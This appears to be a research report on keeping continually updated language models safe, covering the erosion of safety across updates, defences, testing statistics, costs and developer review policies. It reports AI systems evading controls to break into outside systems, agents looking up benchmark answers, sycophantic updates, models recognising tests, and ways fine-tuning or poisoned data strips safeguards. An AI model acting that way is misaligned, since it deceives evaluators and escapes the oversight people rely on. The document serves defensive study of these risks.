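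| Method | Mistral: harmful requests followed | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests followed | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No defence | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Training on safe answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

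Training on safe answers almost eliminated harmful compliance, but the models then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, which few companies would accept in a released model. Training on equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers cut Mistral's refusals by 11 to 15 points on a harder set of harmless requests, but it also made the model comply with slightly more harmful ones.

Guo and colleagues had less success with the same idea. Their model's score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three updates, even though safety data made up 10% of each update. They used a different collection of safety examples, and their score also counts truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusals may do little to protect. Qi and colleagues found that adding more safety data soon stopped helping. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca cut the share of responses with the worst rating from 31.8% to 21.8%,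 but with 1,000 examples the share was still 22.1%.

Choosing the examples well seems to matter more than adding many. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. They selected harmless examples to which a deliberately misaligned model assigned much lower probability than a normal model did, and excluded refusals. Adding 5% more training data chosen this way reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 94%, compared with about 87% for randomly chosen examples. For the Composer update estimated earlier at $400, 5% more data would cost about $20. But Dubiński and colleagues' findings suggest that a model could score well on the standard questions and still behave badly in other contexts.

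### Staying close to the reviewed model

In the table above, matching the original model worked best on Llama because it kept compliance with harmful requests low without adding refusals. The original Mistral model already complied with half of all harmful requests, and matching it preserved that behavior. A limit on drift can only be as good as the original model, so it suits a developer who has already reviewed one version thoroughly.

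The choice of prompts matters as much here as for other kinds of forgetting. Kaczér and colleagues applied a KL penalty to the new training data. It reduced emergent misalignment by more than 90%, but it also prevented the model from learning a task in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. The model scored between 0% and 1% on the altered versions, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm. Applying the penalty only to safety prompts, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did in their experiments, avoids most of this conflict.

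### Protecting the safety-relevant weights

A developer can also try to find the part of the model that produces safe behaviour and keep updates from changing it. In SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues first measure which combinations of adapter weights most affect the model's answers to 500 safety examples, and they repeat this before each update. During training, they remove most of the part of each weight change that would alter those combinations, and they add a KL penalty on the safety examples. After each update, they test the model on 200 harmful requests. If its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, they briefly train it on safety data again.

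| Safety score after | No defence | 10% safety data | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| 1 update | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| 3 updates | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| 5 updates | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Most of the benefit came from restricting the weight changes. The model learned its new subjects nearly as well as it did without protection, and each training step took about 18% longer. General methods against forgetting did much worse. With elastic weight consolidation, for example, the model scored only 52.1 after three updates.

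Even with SafeAnchor, the score fell by about two points per update. If it kept falling at that rate, a model updated daily would lose half its original score in less than a month. Training on daily feedback would probably do less damage than training on a whole new subject, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough sequence of updates could leave too little room for learning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also give a reason to doubt that safety keeps relying on the same mechanism inside a model. They tracked the internal pattern associated with refusal and found that training on safe answers changed it considerably, yet produced the fewest harmful responses. In Llama, suppressing the pattern after that training removed only 6% of refusals, compared with 71% in the version that had matched the original model. A developer therefore has to test the behaviour directly rather than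 rely on whether the original mechanism was preserved.

### Filtering the data

Filters can remove some openly harmful training examples, and better filters could remove more. In 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had written for training, while GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst rating. But a filter for harmful content won't flag code exercises or German news summaries, even if training on them would weaken safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes this point and proposes scoring each example by how much it would degrade safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise selects examples by the weight changes they would cause.

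That approach looks promising because some examples do far more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of the bad data made a model misaligned 20% of the time, while another subset of the same size made it misaligned up to 60% of the time. This also means that a filter that catches 95% of bad examples may miss the worst ones.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can pass its misalignment to another model through number sequences, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations. Replay and self-distillation both train a new version of a model on material from an earlier one. If the earlier version is misaligned, checking its text for harmful words may not prevent the new version from becoming misaligned too.

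### Shared updates and personal adapters

An adapter's small size does not make it safer than a full update. The models that lost their safeguards in the two studies of repeated updates were trained with adapters, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. A separate, unmerged adapter does limit the damage to one customer, and deleting it restores exactly the model that reviewers approved.

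Retraining each adapter from the base model stops safety losses from accumulating, as it does with other kinds of forgetting. If an outside classifier flags a request as dangerous, the provider could also switch the adapter off for that conversation and let the base model answer. The server would have to recompute the conversation's KV cache, but this adds little compute if it happens rarely.

Owners can remove safeguards from a personal adapter more easily than from a shared model. Someone who wants a model without safeguards could reject every refusal until their adapter learned to comply, whereas their feedback to a shared model would be a tiny fraction of the total. Qi and colleagues needed only ten training examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. A provider of personal adapters would need to prevent user feedback from changing refusals, for example by discarding feedback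 on them. Strangers can also influence a personal adapter through the documents and emails it learns from, and an assistant with access to someone's accounts is a tempting target.

When all users share the same update, one mistake or successful attack reaches everyone, so an attacker has much more to gain. Removing the harm means returning to an earlier checkpoint and losing the useful things the model has learned from all users since then. But the developer can spend far more on defending a single model, by adding carefully chosen safety data to every update and comparing the result with the last thoroughly reviewed version.

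Personal adapters are safer against accidental damage, as long as the provider keeps them unmerged and retrains them from the reviewed base, but the shared model is safer against deliberate misuse by a customer. An organisation's adapter falls between the two. One employee has less influence over it than over a personal adapter, but a poisoned document could affect all the staff.

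## How can a developer tell whether an update has made the model worse?

A developer can usually detect a large loss in an ability it tests. Small losses take thousands of test items to detect, and some losses occur in abilities nobody thought to test. A developer with one shared model can manage both problems by combining tests, gradual release and long-term comparisons, but fully testing a million personal versions would cost far more than updating them.

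### Why ordinary regression tests are not enough

Software engineers keep tests with known correct results and rerun them after every change. If a function converted dates correctly yesterday and fails today, today's change broke it. The engineers also know which parts of the program they changed and can concentrate on those.

Neither habit works well for a model. An update changes weights throughout the network, so training on file paths could affect answers about tax law. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so even without an update it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave conflicting answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Also, nobody can list everything people use a general model for.

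An average score can rise even when a model gets worse at tasks some users rely on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a gain of seven points on its index for coding agents, but the score on DeepSWE, one of the tests in that index, fell from 72% to 68%. The affected group can also be too small for its loss to show in the average. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time for everyone, and an update raises that to 91% for most users but cuts it to 70% for the 2% who work in an old programming language. The average still rises to 90.6%, so a developer who checks only the average would ship the update.

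Kaplan found the same problem in tests of a model's character. Fine-tuning two small models on subtly harmful medical advice made them more self-interested and more willing to help with dangerous requests. A single score across all the questions would not have shown the change, because it was concentrated in a few traits.

### How many test items does it take?

Suppose the old version answers 90% of questions correctly and the new one 89%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (this is the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when nothing has changed. If each version answers its own random set of questions:

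items per version = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 14,750

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates, and the term in brackets measures how much individual results vary. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a fall of half a point takes about four times as many items as detecting a fall of one point.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing them one by one. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then add no noise. Only the changed results matter:

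items = 7.85 × (share newly wrong + share newly right − fall²) ÷ fall²

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Items needed to detect the one-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 8,630 |
| 3% | 2% | 3,920 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,560 |

Pairing helps most when an update changes little, as routine updates usually do. But randomness limits the benefit. If 7% of results would flip even without an update, the developer needs about 5,500 items. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

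When a test's questions are related, its score is less precise than the number of questions suggests. Miller found that the true uncertainty on DROP, a test that asks many questions about each passage of text, was about three times what a simple calculation gave when it treated the questions as unrelated. A developer would need roughly nine times as many questions to get the precision that calculation implied.

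Few tests of agents come close to these numbers. Artificial Analysis' current suite includes 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 132 from FrontierCode 2.0, each attempted three times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With the values in Miller's example, a developer using 66 tasks and three attempts could reliably detect only falls of about 16 points or more. Even if exactly the same tasks were difficult for both versions, the limit would be about 11 points. Many published comparisons have this weakness. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for such statistics, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

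### Twenty tests and a false alarm

Testing each ability separately would reveal losses that an average hides, but every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of reporting a change that isn't there:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Half of those alarms would be apparent gains, but the chance of an apparent fall is still about 40%. A developer who updated every five hours and rejected every version with an apparent fall would discard about 700 harmless updates a year.

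The usual correction is to require stronger evidence on each metric. Setting the false-alarm rate at 0.25% for each of the 20 metrics brings the overall rate back to about 5%, but each metric then needs 90% more items for the same power. In the middle row of the table, the requirement rises from 3,920 items per metric to about 7,450, or nearly 150,000 for all 20.

Before setting any thresholds, a developer can compare the old version with itself, which Kaplan calls a null test. Any difference is noise. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model's own variability rather than from the AI grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

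### Losses too small to see

Small losses can build up over some 1,750 updates a year, but each is almost impossible to detect on its own. If each update lowered the model's score on some ability by a hundredth of a percentage point, detecting one such loss would take nearly 16 million test items, even if only 2% of results changed between versions, so every version would pass its test against the previous one.

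Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug has to be only "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in simulations of diagnostic software that keeps changing. They measured the share of sick patients the software identified (sensitivity) and the share of healthy ones it cleared (specificity). An update passed if it improved one measure and lost no more than five points on the other.

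In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the loss alternating between the two. Each update looked acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. When the rule compared each version only with its predecessor, the software ended up significantly worse on both.

Comparing each update with a fixed reference solves this problem because the losses add up until they are large enough to detect. In the example above, the model would be one point below its original release after 100 updates, or about three weeks. A test of a few thousand items could then detect the drop, although pairing would save fewer items as the two versions became less similar.

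But comparing with the original release alone is also unsafe. If a model has improved by ten points since its release, an update could lose nine of them and still pass. Feng and colleagues simulated software that first improved and then alternately declined and improved. In that simulation, comparing only with the first version worked about as badly as approving every update.

Their solution is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far and to limit the expected number of bad approvals, which they set at 0.2 in any 15 consecutive updates. In simulations, this controlled bio-creep while letting most useful changes through. At Cursor's pace, however, the same limit would permit about 23 bad approvals a year. The simulations also used only two measures and a patient population that mostly stayed the same, whereas a general model has thousands of abilities and users whose requests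 keep changing. A practical version for a language model would compare each update with its predecessor, the last thoroughly reviewed release, and the best version so far on each important test.

The developer can reuse the reference model's saved answers only if the testing software stays the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) notes that the programs that run and grade agent tests get new versions every few weeks. A correct, publicly announced fix to one grader moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A developer who changes the grader therefore has to regrade the saved answers, and one who changes the tools an agent uses has to run the reference model again.

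Using the same questions 1,750 times causes a problem that builds more slowly. Some versions will pass because they happen to suit those questions, and the developer will keep choosing them. Feng and colleagues avoided this by testing each version only on data collected after it was proposed. To do the same, a language-model developer would need a steady supply of new questions and would have to run the reference model on them too.

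### What does testing cost?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by academic researchers, provides the best public accounts of what this testing costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, using nine models. Running the tests on hundreds of machines at once cut the time from weeks to hours. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on most of the HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. The most expensive models cost far more to test, with a single run of one benchmark, GAIA, costing $2,829.

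Those prices mostly cover one attempt per task, which gives little information about reliability. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test on which agents had a 60% success rate in a single run, but only 25% when they had to succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole HAL evaluation eight times would raise its cost to about $320,000.

Newer models can cost more to test because their developers charge more for each token. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that running the Artificial Analysis suite once cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8, whose tokens are half the price. Under a later version of the suite, GPT-6 Astra (Max) averaged $6.24 and 19 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The average cost was $10.85 for Claude Fable 5.1,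 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Long office projects with thousands of source files are the most expensive, at $17.79 per task for Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5, according to The Decoder.

Limiting how long an agent may work would save money, but the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *More compute, more capability* that such limits make models look less capable than they are.

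These prices can be multiplied by the number of versions:

| Form of updating | New versions a year | At $800 each | At $9,940 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, weekly | 52 | $42,000 | $517,000 |
| Shared model, every five hours | 1,752 | $1.4 million | $17 million |
| 1,000 organisations, weekly | 52,000 | $42 million | $517 million |
| A million users, nightly | 365 million | $292 billion | $3.6 trillion |

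A developer testing its own model pays for computing rather than the list price, so its costs would be lower, perhaps much lower. That wouldn't change the conclusion for personal versions. Even a ten-cent test of 100 short questions would cost $3 per user per month if run nightly, more than four times the estimated cost of training the adapters. If 5% of results changed, the test could reliably detect only a fall of about six points or more.

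A developer updating one shared model can afford the suites in the table, but not enough attempts to detect small losses in agent work. If task difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, detecting a one-point fall in the score takes about 26,000 attempts per version, even when the same tasks are hard for both versions. At the $7.09 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, each update would cost about $185,000 to test. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 2,900 attempts and cost about $21,000. It makes sense to run a small suite on every update and a large one every week or month.

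Choosing tasks carefully makes the small suite more useful. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since a task that all agents pass or all fail doesn't help rank them. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the agents' ranking, though it predicted their scores less well. This filter has a serious drawback for regression testing because it discards the tasks that agents almost always complete, which users have come to depend on and where a failure would do the most harm.

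### Letting live traffic find the problem

Providers can try an update on people's real work, which is a far larger test than any benchmark. In an A/B test, they give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare how the two groups respond. Cursor and Baseten both do this.

In an A/B test, each user sees only one version, so the comparison is unpaired and needs the larger sample of about 14,750 results per version. Cursor's Tab model, with 400 million requests a day, could collect that many from 1% of its traffic in about five minutes, though many requests would come from the same people and so add less information. A company whose 500 employees each run ten sessions a day would need six working days. One person working at the same rate would need more than 11 years, so A/B tests are too slow for a personal version.

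Live tests also measure only what users notice and react to. Someone who receives subtly wrong medical advice may be satisfied with it. Some regressions even please users. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, yet the update did well in offline tests and a limited A/B test. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company gave their doubts too little weight.

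A gradual rollout limits the damage from anything the tests miss. The provider might send the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, stopping if complaints or error rates rise. The early stages can still miss rare failures. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000 and the first stage covers 100,000 conversations, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear. In a five-hour cycle, the next version would also be ready before a careful rollout of the last one had reached everyone. Lengthening the cycle would allow time for the rollout, but the model would then be trained on staler feedback.

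Overlapping changes are also hard to tell apart. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained for six weeks about falling quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product, none of which affected the underlying API. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Regular weight updates would have added dozens more possible causes.

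Like any other comparison with a predecessor, an A/B test against the previous version can miss a slow decline over many updates. A provider could always keep a small group of users on last quarter's version for comparison, but this requires running a second copy of the model on separate servers, and those users miss three months of improvements.

### Going back, or staying put

With automatic rollback, the provider sets limits in advance, for example on error rates or rejected edits, and the system restores the previous version when the new one exceeds them. This works well for sudden failures, such as a model that stops calling its tools correctly. It does not catch slow decline, and limits that are too tight would trigger rollbacks on random variation.

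Rollback gets harder when a problem takes days to notice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. With a new version every five hours, 14 more would have come out by then, each trained on top of the faulty one and partly on feedback about its answers. The developer could find the faulty update in about four rounds of testing, halving the list of suspects each time. It would then have to return to the last good version and redo the later training.

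Business customers can avoid most of this by pinning a version, which means using one fixed set of weights until they choose to switch. A bank can then test a new version on its own documents before switching, and those tests cover its needs much better than the developer's could. Pinning works only if a model's name always refers to the same weights. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the same name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

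Pinning only postpones a regression. When the provider retires the old version, the customer receives more than a year of changes at once. Each pinned version also needs its own copy of the model in memory and enough traffic to fill a batch. A provider that offered a new pinned version every month and supported each for 16 months would have to run 16 of them alongside the live model. Customers on pinned versions contribute no fresh feedback to the live model.

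### Tests that AI systems write and grade

AI systems can turn complaints into new test questions, grade thousands of long answers overnight, and read records of an agent's work that no person would have time to read. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect such records and found problems that final scores alone would not have shown. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. One of the agent programs also had access to leaked test data, which invalidated its results.

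An AI grader makes mistakes, but many of them cancel out when the same grader marks both versions of the model. The grader's weights therefore have to stay fixed while the tested model changes. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from different companies for some of its tests, and always gives a particular check to the same model so that results remain comparable. Kaplan points out that a change will still not appear in the scores if it falls entirely within the grader's blind spot. Similarly, an AI that writes tests can only test for problems it thinks of or finds in complaints.

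Test conditions can also hide a change. One of Kaplan's two models could reason at length before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Many products shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer has to test both settings, which roughly doubles the work.

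### Checking a million adapters

A provider of personal versions can test a random sample of adapters each night. If it tests 300 and none fails, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all adapters are faulty. With a million users, nearly 10,000 adapters could still be faulty. Lowering that limit to 100 would require a sample of about 30,000. Sampling would reveal a training mistake that affected many people, but it would almost certainly miss a single adapter trained on a poisoned email.

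The provider could run 200 standard prompts through every adapter, calculate how far the output probabilities had moved from the base model's, and test the adapters with the largest changes. The measurement requires no written answers and no grader. For a model the size of Composer and prompts of 500 tokens, it would cost about 8 cents per user per month at the rates used earlier. However, it may flag adapters that changed in the way the user wanted, and miss some that changed little on the standard prompts but a lot in the user's own work.

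Keeping old adapters is cheaper still. A week of nightly attention-only adapters takes up less than 1.5 gigabytes and costs about 3 cents a month to store, so every user could have a button that restores yesterday's version. That would fix an assistant that suddenly became rude or forgot a project. It wouldn't help someone whose assistant had become slightly worse at spotting errors in contracts, because they wouldn't know to press it.

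## How much safety review does each update need, and who can do it?

A routine update usually needs much less review than a new frontier model. If it adds no dangerous ability, the developer can rely on most of the earlier capability tests. The developer still has to recheck the model's behaviour, because even a tiny update can weaken refusals. Automated tests can do this for every version. Outside experts and executives can't work at that pace, so they would have to review the model at fixed intervals or when the tests show a substantial change.

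### What happens before a frontier release

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, when they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. Other tests covered hacking and the ability to automate AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran its own tests of research ability, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's.

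Alignment tests check for signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions. For this release, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into stages and requires the model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next. The table is based on a Japanese news account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

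| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Before staff can use a model for real work, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions. It also replays recorded sessions from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, it runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and it looks again at any alerts from internal use. Outside testers examine the most capable models.

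Senior staff then decide whether to go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk assessments and inform the board. The board must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

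Release dates give a rough idea of how long safety review takes. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June, as Patel notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. System cards for later models came out three and seven weeks apart, on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, though work on one model can overlap with work on the next. A single difficult question can take weeks to settle. By 18 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might reach the company's highest category for hacking ability, and it announced a firm conclusion two weeks later.

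Outside review is even slower. When Anthropic sends a risk assessment to an external reviewer, it asks for public comments within 30 days. A model on Cursor's five-hour update cycle would go through 144 versions in that time.

### When does a changed model need a new assessment?

Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

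This rule handles small capability gains well because an update without its own analysis doesn't move the reference point, so gains add up across updates until they trigger a new analysis. But the trigger for public models depends only on capability. The sequential updates described earlier made models much more willing to follow harmful requests, and that could happen without any rise in capability.

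OpenAI sets a broader trigger in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it promises to update a model's safety report if something has "materially undermined" the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. One example it gives is that "the model's capabilities materially change through further post-training", meaning training after the initial stage on general text. Riskier uses of the model and serious incidents also count. These promises apply to models covered by the EU AI Act. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update.

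It makes an exception if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That is sensible when releases are far apart, but a developer that improved its model every week would always qualify. The exception works only if the next version gets a report of its own.

Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version relies more on judgement and calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

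Words such as "materially" and "significantly" leave the developer to decide whether an updated model has changed enough to need further testing, and the developer has to run some tests to decide. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run a "light touch" evaluation to help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated report. If updates became routine, a similar check would need to be mandatory for every version.

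### Reviews are getting stricter while releases speed up

OpenAI tightened its procedures after an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞.

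OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for concern. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model in that category, so it needed stronger safeguards.

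On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company would like this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

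Both of these policies would be awkward for continual learning. A live reinforcement-learning loop like Cursor's never finishes, so the developer would have to keep updating the safety documentation. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without internet access because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In a live loop, the model being trained is already working on customers' computers. The developer could still compute each update on a sealed cluster, but every new checkpoint would then have to move from research to public use within hours.

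Stricter monitoring also requires more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the increase at 20% during development and forecasts longer release cycles. For the Composer update estimated earlier at $400, 20% would be $80, so the delay would matter far more than the added expense.

Yet frontier releases have not slowed overall. Gemini 4 Neon, which came out the day OpenAI published its three stages, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's third release in ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor.

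One reason is that reviewers increasingly assess what has changed since the previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in tests of chemical and biological risk. For misalignment risk, it relies on the overall assessment in the company's August Risk Report. The table of contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise lists the alignment section of the next system card as an update "as a Delta".

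Even a review limited to what changed in an update has to cover a broad range of behaviour. In tests of computer use and coding without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. In long conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A rule that triggers review based on capability would not have led anyone to look for these changes.

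### Does an evaluation expire?

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that continual learning undermines the usual safety evaluation, because the weights of a model that learns while in service soon differ from the ones evaluators tested.

The Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months, with no attacker involved. Some users are security researchers, and it learns more about attacking software from their conversations. Others complain when it refuses a request, often for legitimate reasons, so it learns that giving in usually satisfies people. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

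The argument applies most directly to a model whose weights change with every interaction. With batch updates, each checkpoint stays fixed until the next one replaces it, so an evaluator can test the same model that users get. The difficulty is finishing the test while the result is still useful.

Evaluations of frozen models can also become outdated. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound because people later find better ways to use the same model. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" came from new evidence about how models behave. Models can also recognise tests without continual learning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't explain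 how those choices changed, which makes it hard to know how much to discount the results.

Still, the Initiative is right that frequent updates make evaluations go out of date faster, though some findings will last much longer than others. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer could separate them. Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. Some concern the models' training, hidden abilities and alignment test results. Others concern the monitoring and containment that should limit the damage if a model misbehaves. A weight update calls the first group into question but leaves the second mostly intact. A reviewer could therefore recheck only the claims the update affects, as long as someone has worked out in advance which ones those are.

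### Does a small adapter need the same review as a new model?

A small update needs less testing for dangerous capabilities than a large one, but about as much for behaviour. An adapter trained on one person's corrections is unlikely to teach a model how to design a weapon, because the corrections contain little information about weapons. But small updates can change behaviour a lot. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, and a single rank-1 adapter made a model broadly misaligned. A rule that exempted adapters below a certain size from review would therefore miss the main danger, which is harmful changes in behaviour.

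Whether a provider can reuse the capability tests depends on how it ran them. If testers measured only what the released model was willing to do, an adapter that weakened its refusals could reveal abilities they never saw. To avoid this, a developer can test a version with reduced safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The result gives an estimate of the harm possible if a customer's adapter removed the refusals. That estimate may be too low, since further training can bring out abilities the testers failed to find.

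Some adapters need more review. A drug company might train one on years of unpublished laboratory records, or use reinforcement learning to improve a model's performance on thousands of chemistry problems. Such an adapter could add real expertise, so the provider should test it for dangerous capabilities in that field. Giving a model new tools can matter as much as changing its weights. OpenAI counts a riskier use or integration of a model as a possible reason to update the model's safety report. Connecting such an adapter to laboratory equipment would be a good example.

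For ordinary personal adapters, reviewing the training process makes more sense than reviewing each adapter. Anthropic already allows for grouping similar models in its risk analysis if it can justify the grouping. A provider could likewise group a million adapters that share a base model, rank, training method and data rules. Reviewers would train some adapters on deliberately bad data and check whether the safeguards held. If they did, each new adapter would need only a short automated test of its refusals.

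This approach fails if someone finds data that gets past the rules. Every adapter depends on the same process, so a weakness in it could affect them all. The outside classifiers that screen requests and answers offer some protection, but less against an assistant that gives subtly bad financial advice.

### Triggers that depend on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The developer would need a saved reference model, a fixed set of prompts, a way to measure drift and a threshold. This check costs little, like the similar one for personal adapters described earlier.

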